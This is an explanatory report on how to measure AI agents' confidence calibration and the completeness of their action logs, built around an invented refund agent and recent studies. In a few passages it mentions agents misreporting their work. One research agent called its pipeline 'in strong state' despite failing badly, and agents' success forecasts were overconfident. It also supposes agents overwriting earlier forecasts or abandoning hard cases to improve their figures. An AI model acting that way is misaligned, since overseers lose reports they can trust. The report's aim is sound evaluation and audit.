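# Measuring the calibration and the action-trace completeness of deployed AI agents

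## What is being measured, and on what kind of system

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task over several turns. The model chooses a tool, reads what the tool returns, and chooses again until the task ends. A company that relies on an agent needs to know how far to trust it in a particular case and, afterwards, what it actually did. Calibration, which bears on trust, is how closely the agent's stated chance of success matches the rate at which it succeeds. Trace completeness is the share of what happened that the stored record shows in enough detail to use. An evaluator can measure both, but needs evidence beyond the agent's own account.

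### Deployed agents

NIST (2026), the United States standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model together with scaffolding software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. The scaffolding, also called a harness, is ordinary code that passes the user's request to the model, carries out the tool calls the model generates, and returns the results to it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A company that swaps the model, rewrites the instructions or adds a tool therefore has a different system, and earlier calibration figures may no longer describe it.

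A deployed agent is one that real users already depend on. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. The interviewed teams used agents for jobs such as preparing insurance approvals for clinicians, helping sales staff with customer care and triaging software incidents. Of the surveyed systems, about 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. More than half coordinated several models, so describing an agent as a single model is often a simplification.

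These figures probably overrepresent the researchers' professional networks, and they date from April to November 2025. The ten-step figure may already be out of date, because Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that the coding agent Claude Code was working on its own for longer. Longer runs produce more to record and give an early mistake more time to spread before anyone checks.

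### One run of a refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month. For each request, the agent decides whether to pay and, before acting, states the probability that its decision will still stand after 30 days. It uses only four values: 0.95 in 5,000 runs, 0.85 in 2,500, 0.70 in 1,500 and 0.50 in 1,000. The runs at 0.50 go to a human reviewer, and the agent acts alone in the rest.

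Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The harness passes her message to the model, along with the shop's refund rules and a list of tools. The model requests an identity check. The harness runs the check and adds the result to the history that the model receives on its next turn. The model then requests the order details, and the order system returns a price of 64 euros and a delivery date nine days ago. The rules allow refunds for damage within 30 days, so the agent decides to pay and reports a confidence of 0.95. It calls the payment service, which returns a transaction number, and emails the customer. When the model requests no further tools, the harness closes the run.

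A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. Researchers also call it a trajectory or an episode, and Anthropic calls it a trial. A step is one turn in a run, in which the agent chooses an action and receives a result. An action is a step that affects or queries something outside the model, such as a tool call, a payment, a message or a file change. The kettle run contains four actions: the identity check, the order lookup, the payment and the email.

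Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, write the same loop in symbols. At step t, the agent applies a policy π to the history so far, h_t, to choose an action, a_t = π(h_t). The environment executes the action and returns an observation, possibly with some randomness, and the loop repeats until the run ends at step N. They use "action" more broadly than the definition above, counting thinking and planning as well. The narrower sense is more useful for an audit, because a plan that the model never carries out does not change the customer's account.

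A probability makes sense here because the model's choices and the tools' responses vary randomly between attempts, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A confidence is a probability, stated by the agent or computed for it, that a defined event such as task success will occur. The refund agent states its own confidence, while Zhang and colleagues compute one by fitting a small statistical model to the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own words during the run. In both cases, a single number covers the whole run.

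The outcome is what happened in the world, coded as success or failure by a rule that the evaluator fixes in advance. It can differ from the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In a test environment, the evaluator can check the database as soon as the run ends. The shop has to wait, because a successful payment to the kettle customer shows only that money moved, and the decision counts as a success only if it still stands a month later.

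A trace is the stored record of a run's steps, with their inputs, results, times and links to one another. Anthropic uses "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for the complete record of a trial. That definition is reasonable in a laboratory, where the harness can keep everything. In deployment the record may be incomplete, so it is safer to distinguish the run (what happened) from the trace (what somebody stored).

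### Calibration and the constant forecast

Let Y equal 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let c be the confidence for that run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard definition. The confidence is calibrated if

Pr(Y = 1 given c = p) = p

for every value p that c takes. That is, of all the runs that received 0.80, 80% succeed, and the same kind of agreement holds at every other value in use. Calibration is therefore a property of groups of runs. A single reversed refund at 0.95 is no evidence of a fault, since one in twenty should go that way.

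For the refund agent the definition makes four separate demands, one for each value:

| Stated confidence | Runs a month | Decisions that stand, if calibrated | Decisions that fail, if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
| 0.85 | 2,500 | 2,125 | 375 |
| 0.70 | 1,500 | 1,050 | 450 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| All runs | 10,000 | 8,425 | 1,575 |

The shop does not yet know whether its agent meets these demands, and it cannot tell from the bottom row alone. Suppose that only 4,500 of the decisions at 0.95 stood, 250 too few, and 750 of those at 0.50 stood, 250 too many. The total would still be 8,425, but the agent would be overconfident where it acts without supervision, and the reviewer would be spending time on cases that were mostly fine.

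A forecast that meets the definition exactly may still be of little use. Assuming the table describes what really happens, 84.25% of all decisions stand. If the agent reported 0.8425 for every request instead of its four values, all 10,000 runs would fall into one group, 84.25% of them would succeed, and the forecast would be perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that a predictor which always reports the overall success rate satisfies the definition but does not distinguish predictions that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely.

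The loss matters in practice because the shop's reviewer has time for only 1,000 cases a month. With the four-valued forecast, she reviews the runs forecast at 0.50 and finds about 500 bad decisions. With the constant forecast, she has no reason to prefer one case over another, so she would review a random thousand, find about 158 bad decisions, and miss the other 1,417 or so.

The constant forecast lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks the runs that succeed above the runs that fail. Forecasting researchers have long distinguished this from calibration. Lin and colleagues trace the distinction to DeGroot and Fienberg, who in 1983 separated calibration from what they called refinement; others use the terms reliability and resolution. Evaluators have since developed separate metrics for the two properties, and a report that covers only one doesn't show how well the system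 does on the other.

Calibration and discrimination diverge to some extent in real agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds, and GAIA sets general research tasks that need web browsing and file handling. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not noticeably improve, and in some of the newest models it got worse. So an agent's confidence can move closer to its average success rate without getting better at predicting which runs will fail.

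The result applies only loosely to the refund agent. The τ-bench part uses 26 tasks, because Rabanser and colleagues left out tasks that earlier work had found to contain errors. They also asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished the task, whereas the refund agent has to state its confidence before it pays.

An agent can be well calibrated without being competent. If half of its decisions fail and it reports 0.50 confidence in every decision, it is perfectly calibrated, but few organizations would keep using it.

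### Trace completeness

A trace can be incomplete because an action is missing or because the record of an action lacks the details needed to reconstruct what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second, in which the log records that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned.

The kettle run illustrates both failures. Suppose the email went out through a separate mail service that the harness does not log, and the entry for the payment lacks the amount. Three of the four actions then appear in the trace, but only two in usable detail. If the customer later complains that she received 46 euros instead of 64, the trace has an entry for her payment but cannot be used to check the amount.

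How much detail a record needs depends on what someone will later have to establish from it. In Nian and colleagues' formal model, each step has a type, an input, an output, a time and a context, which includes details such as whether a person had approved the step and who had requested it. A record entry is a partial observation of one or more steps. They ask for a record of policy-relevant actions, which are those an auditor would need to see to judge compliance, rather than of everything inside the AI model. These actions include tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handoffs to another agent.

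A trace that omits an email the agent sent looks the same as the trace of a run in which the agent sent no email, so counting the entries more carefully will not reveal the gap. The shop has to compare the trace with a record that somebody else kept, in this case the mail service's log. This problem affects calibration less.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

People want complete traces mostly because someone will have to answer for it if something goes wrong. Nian and colleagues give the example of a company agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

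Accountability, auditability and auditing refer to different things. Accountability is the goal, which is that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behavior from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. If a company commissions an audit of a system that is not auditable, it will not get a defensible answer.

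Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition, since they define auditability as whatever makes accountability possible. Their view that most deployed agents today could not answer the three questions with confidence is more contestable. It is plausible, but it remains a judgment with thinner support. They scanned six open-source projects with their own tool and counted security flaws as a proxy for gaps in the record, and they examined no commercial deployments. They acknowledge these limits.

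The trace can show an auditor that the refund agent paid a disputed claim at a stated confidence of 0.85 with no human review. To judge whether the shop was reasonable to allow that, the auditor would also need calibration figures showing how often past decisions at 0.85 had stood. The two measurements are linked because the trace connects each stated confidence to the outcome of the same run, so a run missing from the record is also missing from the calibration figures. Both measurements need evidence from outside the agent, since its own report cannot establish that a decision stood for 30 days or that the trace is complete.

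## Defining the forecast and obtaining a confidence

An evaluator must first decide which event the confidence refers to, then when to ask for it, how to get a number, and what to store with it.

### Choosing the event

Suppose that the refund agent reports 0.95 in each of 100 runs and nobody at the shop has written down what the figure refers to. Suppose also that the payment system carries out 99 of the decisions without an error, 95 comply with the refund rules, and 90 still stand after 30 days. Then 0.95 is four points too low as a forecast that the payment will go through, exactly right for compliance, and five points too high for a decision that lasts. Unless the shop has chosen one of these events beforehand, whoever writes up the results can pick the one that makes the agent look best.

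Agents' spontaneous remarks are often too vague to count as forecasts. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of agents on machine-learning research, describes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. The remark was badly wrong, but it cannot go in a calibration table because it has no probability, no threshold for "strong" and no date for checking. The agent would have made a forecast if it had written "The average score will exceed 3,395 when the run ends, probability 0.7."

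The event can concern a single step, the whole task or a later review. A forecast that the current step is correct looks useful for stopping a bad action in time, but the outcome is often hard to define. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that a long task usually has many valid solutions, so several different actions may be right at the same step. Hathidara therefore asks for a number at every step but ties it to the end of the run:

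c_t ≈ Pr(Y = 1 given h_t),

where h_t is the history up to step t and Y is the success of the whole run. Step-level events still make sense where a step has its own test, such as whether an identity check matched the right customer. But an evaluator cannot simply multiply step confidences to get one for the task, since failures at different steps are not independent.

Task success is easy to score when tests exist, but whether the work survives a later review, which takes longer to observe, may be closer to what an organization cares about. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a forecast about later review. Before the experiment, twelve of the coauthors estimated the probability that an agent would produce a paper that the original researchers would rate at or above a stated grade. Two answered 10% or less and five answered 20–30%. Because the question specifies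 who will judge the paper and what grade it must reach, a reader can check the answers afterwards.

The refund agent's forecast is about whether a decision will still stand after 30 days, and it needs a rule for runs that go to the human reviewer. If the reviewer overturns the agent's proposed decision, the forecast counts as a failure, even though the customer got the right result.

### Asking before, during or after the run

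A forecast made before the run helps someone decide whether to give the agent the task, while one made afterwards helps them decide whether to accept that particular result. The later forecast might be better, since the forecaster has seen the work.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. A separate agent, built on the same model as the one that wrote the code, estimated the probability of success. Before the run, it saw the task description and could read the existing code but not execute anything. After the run, it also saw the proposed change, known as a patch. In a further condition, the prompt told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate. The means below come from the published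 success rates and signed gaps.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean forecast before | Mean forecast after | Mean forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every forecast in the table is far too high. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks but forecast 77% when reviewing the results. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 0.3.

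Kaddour and colleagues used AUROC to compare how well the forecasts ranked the tasks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Asking before the run gave 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, and asking afterwards gave 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. The earlier forecast scored higher for all three models despite using less information, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for Claude runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the run and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. With so few solved tasks, the results do not show that seeing the finished patch helped.

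A possible reason is that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of a setting's exact name. After seeing a tidy implementation, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. During a run, a drop in confidence was little use as a warning of failure. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell by about as much in the runs that succeeded as in those that failed.

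Looking for bugs brought the forecasts closer to the success rate for all three models. In a fix to a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer approved a one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field, and rightly gave the change only a 25% chance. The extra checking raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

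For GPT, though, the bug-hunting prompt lowered confidence almost equally on solved and failed tasks, by 0.11 and 0.12. It made the reviewer more pessimistic but no better at spotting failures. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the ordinary forecasts to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. ECE is the average gap between confidence and success rate over groups of forecasts with similar confidence. Gemini and Claude lowered their confidence more on failures, which suggests the prompt helped them distinguish failures from successes, but again the samples were too small to establish this.

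All the tasks are coding tasks, and newer models have replaced all three that Kaddour and colleagues tested. Given Rabanser and colleagues' findings, the gaps in the table may overstate how overconfident current agents are, but there is less reason to think that newer agents can identify their own failures.

The point at which a model is asked for its confidence affects calibration, even when the evidence stays the same. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that search an encyclopedia several times before answering a question. The models gave one confidence after the last search (evidence confidence) and another after the answer (answer confidence). Averaged over eight question sets, the ECE of an untrained Qwen2.5-7B model was 0.557 for evidence confidence and 0.633 for answer confidence. AUROC hardly differed, at 0.570 and 0.581.

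Xu and colleagues then altered the model's internal state at different points in the text. Altering it at the evidence confidence changed the later answer confidence much more than altering it at the answer. The answer confidence seems to depend largely on the evidence confidence, so an evaluator who collects both should not treat them as independent measurements. The refund agent forecasts after looking up the order and before paying, so its forecast is closest to evidence confidence.

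### Six ways to get a number

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Text output | A few extra words | Overconfidence, with many forecasts at the same high values |
| Agreement across repeated samples | Text output, and a task that is safe to repeat | A full run per sample | Repeated runs share a mistake |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model's provider | Almost nothing | Certainty about wording passes for certainty about success |
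| Separate reviewing model | The trace | Another model session | The reviewer approves work that looks plausible |
| Model fitted to features of the whole run | Token probabilities and runs with known outcomes | Labelling some hundreds of runs | Poor transfer to other kinds of task |
| Training against outcomes | The model's weights and many runs with known outcomes | A training run | The model mostly learns the average success rate |

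Asking for a probability works with any model, so it is the usual starting point. In one of their baselines, Zhang and colleagues instructed the agent to end its answer with a percentage. The ECE was 0.121 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 0.454 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and 0.656 on HLE, a set that is hard even for experts. The agents apparently didn't lower their confidence enough as the questions got harder.

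Repeated sampling calculates confidence from repeated attempts at the task rather than from the agent's own estimate. If eight of ten attempts reach the same result, the confidence is 0.8. The shop cannot do this with live refunds, since ten attempts could produce ten payments. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, tried a version that needs only one run. A model reads the finished run, judges ten times whether it succeeded, and reports the share of "true" verdicts as the confidence.

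Agreement can still be misleading. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models before the run whether the task would pass. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Repeated samples from a single model are likely to share even more mistakes.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. Averaging these probabilities over the last step or the whole run gives a confidence score with almost no extra computation, if the model's supplier releases them. The score measures how predictable the text was to the model, and a wrong answer can be very predictable. On one HLE question about the pitch of a folk song's last note, the last-step score was 0.973 but the answer was wrong.

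Rescaling the scores can hide this weakness. Zhang and colleagues applied temperature scaling, a correction with a single fitted parameter, to the last-step scores on GPQA. ECE fell from 0.424 to 0.139, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.614 to 0.610. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports an extreme case. For a small coding model working in a command shell, corrected token probabilities had an ECE of only 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.482, no better than chance. The forecast was close to the model's 22.5% success rate in every run, so it was in effect the constant forecast from the previous section.

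A separate reviewing model reads the trace and judges the work, as in the after-run conditions of Kaddour and colleagues. In King and colleagues' method, the reviewer splits the claim that the agent accomplished its task into smaller claims that it can check one at a time, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "the change introduced no new defect". It attaches evidence from the trace to each smaller claim and marks whether that evidence supports the claim, undermines it or cannot settle it. It then gives each smaller claim a probability and multiplies the probabilities, assuming that the claims are independent given the trace.

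On runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, this method had lower calibration error than the other methods tested on all three benchmarks, at $0.04 to $0.07 per estimate. Most of the gain came from scoring the claims separately, since telling a reviewer to think in terms of claims helped less. However, the method depends on the trace, so gaps in it can make the confidence unreliable as well as the audit. For example, if the harness never logged the email to the kettle customer, the reviewer has no evidence about what it contained.

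### A model fitted to the whole run

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, also starts from token probabilities but keeps more of the pattern than an average does. It turns each run into 48 numbers. Nineteen describe how confidence changes from one step to the next, 14 describe the first and last steps, ten describe how much the probabilities fluctuate, and five describe the length of the run and its steps. A logistic model then computes

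C = σ(w·x + b),

where x holds the 48 numbers, w their weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights come from past runs with known outcomes. A reduced version sets many of them to zero. With only a few hundred labelled runs, such a simple model was steadier than the neural networks that Zhang and colleagues tried.

On GPQA, the reduced version had an ECE of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.706, both better than for rescaled last-step probabilities. On HLE, its ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.436 for the rescaled probabilities, but its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.644 compared with 0.628. Most of the improvement on the hardest questions was therefore in the level of confidence, and the scores separated successes from failures only slightly better.

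The fitted weights don't always carry over to other datasets. A version trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, but had an ECE of 0.304 on GPQA. A version trained on a multiple-choice exam set had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, the web-research benchmark, which was not among the seven. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a model fitted to GAIA itself. The GAIA model ranked the runs better, however, scoring 0.686 against 0.647. A shop that adopted a ready-made calibrator would still need its own outcomes to check whether it worked on refunds.

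Mammen and colleagues independently tested HTC on shell, database and Python tasks run by three small open models. HTC ranked the runs better than corrected token probabilities in all nine combinations of model and task type. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations did better still, with a best AUROC between 0.704 and 0.842, but they need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have. HTC as tested needs the complete run, so it could help the shop choose decisions to recheck but could not supply the confidence that the agent has to give before it pays.

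### Training the agent to forecast

The remaining approach changes the agent itself. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to state a confidence at every step and rewarded each number according to how the run ended:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)².

If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p, so the agent gains nothing on average by exaggerating. During live training, the agent made six attempts at each task, and the result of each attempt was the label for every step in that attempt.

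In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, training cut ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the variant, without reducing task success. Hathidara attributes much of this to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, closer to the 5.7% of all steps that belonged to successful runs. Discrimination also improved somewhat, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790.

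The agent became better at recognizing hard tasks early on, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In TextWorld, another text game, the ability to tell attempts apart did improve in the opening steps. Recognizing hard tasks may be enough for routing work to a person, but it would help less in deciding which of two attempts to accept.

Xu and colleagues train both of their confidences, evidence and answer, with a reward modelled on a bet:

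reward = (2q − 1) × c,

where q is the quality of the answer from 0 to 1. They limit c to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 when computing the reward. Unlike Hathidara's, this reward does not favor an honest probability. If an answer is either right or wrong and has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.4 × c, so the agent does best by stating 0.9 or more.

Compared with ordinary training for correct answers, DualStake lowered the average ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.518 to 0.178 and raised AUROC from 0.552 to 0.712, with accuracy almost unchanged. Training only the evidence confidence left ECE at 0.463, so the answer confidence needs its own reward even though the evidence confidence influences it. A rival method with a squared-error reward had a slightly higher ECE on this model (0.188) but a lower one on the instruction-tuned version (0.134, against 0.160 for DualStake). The benefit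 therefore seems to come mainly from training on outcomes, and the betting rule may add little. Both papers used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial agents.

### Storing the forecast

A forecast is evidence only if the evaluator can show that it was made before the outcome and can tell what it meant. The following record is an invented example of what the shop might store for the kettle run.

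| Field | Kettle run | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | R-48213 | Links the forecast to the trace and the outcome |
| Confidence and original reply | 0.95, from "95%" | Lets someone check how the software read the reply |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:14:07 | Shows that the forecast preceded the payment |
| Event and deadline | Nobody reverses the decision by 2 April 2026 | Fixes what counts as success |
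| Point in the run | After the order lookup, before the payment | Keeps forecasts made with different information apart |
| Method and prompt | Agent's own statement, prompt version 7 | A change of wording can move the number |
| System version | Model, harness and tool versions | A changed agent needs fresh calibration figures |

The forecast's timestamp should come from the shop's clock, because the model can write any date. If the agent forecasts again later in the run, the shop should add a second record and leave the first unchanged. Otherwise the agent could revise 0.95 to 0.50 after a failed payment, and the file would show only the 0.50, which looks sensible.

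When the agent gives no readable confidence, the shop should leave the field empty, record why, and report how often this happens. Hathidara's software enters 0.5 in these cases, while Xu and colleagues enter zero. Either may be workable in training, but both distort a calibration record by adding forecasts the agent never made. The effect could be large. In one of Hathidara's tests on a simulated shopping site, the untrained model gave a readable confidence only 8% of the time and scored an AUROC of 0.502, about what it would have scored with 0.5 entered every time.

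The file should also include the plan for judging the forecasts, with its own date. Hathidara decided in advance that the main test would be whether early confidence could separate good and bad attempts at the same task. None of the trained ALFWorld agents passed it. Because the criterion was already on record, gains on other measures could not be substituted for it.

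## Collecting real outcomes to compare it with

The shop can check a stored forecast only after it learns the outcome. Outcomes are easy to get on a benchmark, where Rabanser and colleagues had one for every task and could run the same task several times. The shop gets one attempt at each refund and learns the result weeks later, if at all. Customers complain when a refund is too small but seldom when it is too large, so the shop never finds out about many bad decisions. Some complaints turn into disputes about who was right. In 1,000 cases a month, the human reviewer may also change the agent's decision before it takes effect, and then nobody learns how the original decision would have turned out.

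### Writing the outcome rule

An outcome rule sets out what counts as success, who decides, and when they stop waiting. In the record of the kettle run, the decision counts as a success if nobody reverses it by 2 April 2026. An overpayment would wrongly count as a success under this rule if nobody looked at the decision again.

To close the gap, the shop can pick some runs and have a member of staff open each file after day 30 and apply the refund rules afresh. A decision in these runs counts as standing if nobody has reversed it by day 30 and the checker would not reverse it either. The agent's prompt needs to word this definition the same way, or the forecast and the outcome will refer to different events.

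The rule also has to cover the awkward cases before they arise. The shop's invented rule might look like this:

| What happened | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reversed the decision, and the checker agrees with it | Success | Both parts of the rule hold |
| The customer complained, but the shop kept to its decision and the checker agrees | Success | A complaint alone does not show a mistake |
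| The shop reversed the decision | Failure | The decision did not last |
| A manager paid out of goodwill after a correct refusal | Failure | The forecast was about lasting, not only about being correct |
| A dispute was still open on day 30 | Unresolved; look again on day 60 | An early guess would favor one side |
| The customer withdrew the request before the agent acted | No outcome; count separately | There was no decision to judge |
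| The agent gave a forecast and then crashed or gave up | Failure | Otherwise abandoning hard cases would improve the figures |
| The reviewer changed the agent's proposal | Failure | The forecast was about the agent's decision, not hers |

The opposite choice would also be reasonable for the goodwill row. A shop that cares more about whether its agent applies the rules correctly would have the agent forecast a different event.

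The 30-day window also limits how soon the shop can score its runs. A reversal shows up on the day it happens, but a success is certain only after the deadline. If the shop scored the last two weeks of runs now, the only known outcomes would be failures. It should wait until every run from a given month has passed its deadline, then score the whole month. March's figures are ready on 30 April at the earliest, or on 30 May if some disputes need 60 days. By then the shop may already have changed the model. A shorter window would produce figures sooner but miss late reversals.

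### Selective labels

The easiest outcomes to collect are the ones the shop already has, the reviewer's judgments and the complaints. They are a poor sample of the agent's work because an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine-learning version to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. In medicine the same problem is called verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. If doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill, the accuracy of a cheaper test among those patients may not hold for everyone else. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that evaluators often have only data collected under the decision system they hope to improve.

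The shop could try to adjust for recorded details of each order, such as the price and the kind of damage. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains why this fails when selection also depends on something that nobody recorded. The order system does not record whether a customer noticed that she had received too much, or whether she would mention it. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) shows that without further assumptions the labelled cases do not determine a model's average error over the whole population. It proposes filling in the missing outcomes with predictions. For refunds, that would mean assuming that unquestioned decisions resemble questioned ones with the same recorded features, and that assumption is in doubt.

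### A random audit

A random audit avoids that assumption because the shop itself sets the chance that each run is checked. In the invented month, the reviewer judges all 1,000 flagged proposals before changing any of them and finds that 600 would have stood. The shop also picks 900 of the other 9,000 runs at random. After the 30 days, checkers find that 730 of those 900 decisions stood.

Pooling the labels gives 1,330 successes in 1,900 runs, or 70.0%. This is too low, because flagged runs make up 53% of the labels but only 10% of the month's work. The remedy is to weight each labelled run by the inverse of its chance of selection:

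estimated success rate = (1/N) × Σ (Y_i / π_i),

where N is the number of runs in the month, the sum covers the labelled runs, Y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and π_i is the probability that the shop would pick run i for labelling. For a flagged run π is 1, so it counts once. For the others π is 900/9,000, or 0.1, so each audited run stands for ten. The estimate is (600 + 7,300)/10,000 = 79.0%.

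The flagged runs add no sampling error, since the reviewer judged them all. The uncertainty comes from the audited runs, which represent 90% of the month and had a success rate of 0.811:

1.96 × 0.9 × √(0.811 × 0.189 / 900) ≈ 0.023.

The weighted figure has a 95% range of 76.7% to 81.3%, or about 2.3 points either way. The agent's mean confidence was 84.25%, about five points above the weighted figure. The pooled figure would make the agent look overconfident by 14 points.

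The weights are valid only if the draw was random and every run had some chance of selection. If a checker swaps a difficult file for an easier one, or a manager exempts the largest customers, the calculation still produces a number, but it no longer describes the whole month. A run that left no trace has no chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, so the shop could check a larger share of the runs it worries about, but very small chances make the estimate unstable. A run with a 1-in-500 chance of selection counts as 500 runs, so its outcome alone moves the monthly rate by five points.

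If 20 of the 900 audited runs were still in dispute on day 60, counting them all as successes instead of failures would raise the estimate by about two percentage points. The shop can report both estimates. Dropping the 20 runs would be riskier, since disputes probably last longest where the decision was doubtful.

### When a person changes the outcome

The figure of 600 depends on the reviewer recording her judgment before she acts. Suppose the shop instead scored the flagged runs by what the customer finally received. After the reviewer corrected the 400 bad proposals, all 1,000 decisions would count as correct, and the estimate would rise to (1,000 + 7,300)/10,000 = 83.0%. The agent's mean confidence would look nearly right, but only because the shop had credited the agent with the reviewer's corrections.

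Her judgment is still a prediction about something that did not happen. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with a much graver case, in which treatment decisions determine which neurological patients have an observed recovery outcome. It uses standard metrics for patients whose outcome is certain and relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened for the rest. Similarly, the shop can report the flagged and unflagged results separately as well as together. For small sums, it could also let a random few of the flagged proposals through unchanged to see how often the reviewer's predictions come true, though some of those refunds would be wrong.

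The reviewer also knows that the agent flags only the runs it gave 0.50, so she may expect mistakes and overturn too many of the agent's decisions. The shop can reduce this bias by mixing some unflagged runs into her queue and hiding the agent's stated confidence from her. The checkers in the audit should not see the confidence either.

### Errors by people and by AI judges

Human labels contain errors even when the labelers have no reason to favor one outcome. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students labeled 931 runs by agents that operate a phone. On average, two students agreed on whether a run had succeeded 88.4% of the time, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people looked for defects in 80 test conversations with a food-ordering agent. One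 flagged 15 conversations and the other nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. If the shop's checkers also miss problems, some of the 730 decisions that "stood" were bad.

Checking 900 files a month is expensive, so many evaluators use an AI judge, a language model that reads the record of a run and labels it a success or a failure. Wang and colleagues compared six judging methods on five models. Accuracy against the final human labels ranged from 76% to 91%, and a simple prompt with a sample of screenshots did about as well as the elaborate methods. The five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may be better. Smaller tests from 2026 suggest that they are, though not uniformly. In two tests of phone agents, a judge and human annotators agreed on 89% of 128 runs (*iOSWorld*) and 97% of 100 runs (*iPrefBench*). In *EVIDENT*, which tests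 agents that work through a graphical interface, three judges had accuracies between 88% and 92% on 126 runs. People and judges in that test rarely disagreed about whether the task had succeeded, but they disagreed more about whether the run contained evidence for the agent's claims, which is closer to what an auditor needs to know.

A judge's accuracy alone is not enough to determine how far its estimated success rate is off. A judge with 89% accuracy could overstate the rate by 11 points, understate it by 11, or get it right because its errors cancel. Wang and colleagues found that some models were too strict and others too lenient. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a clear case of strictness.

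Across 80 computer tasks, its judge failed five of the 20 that people had passed and passed none that people had failed, so the measured pass rate was 18.8% instead of 25.0%.

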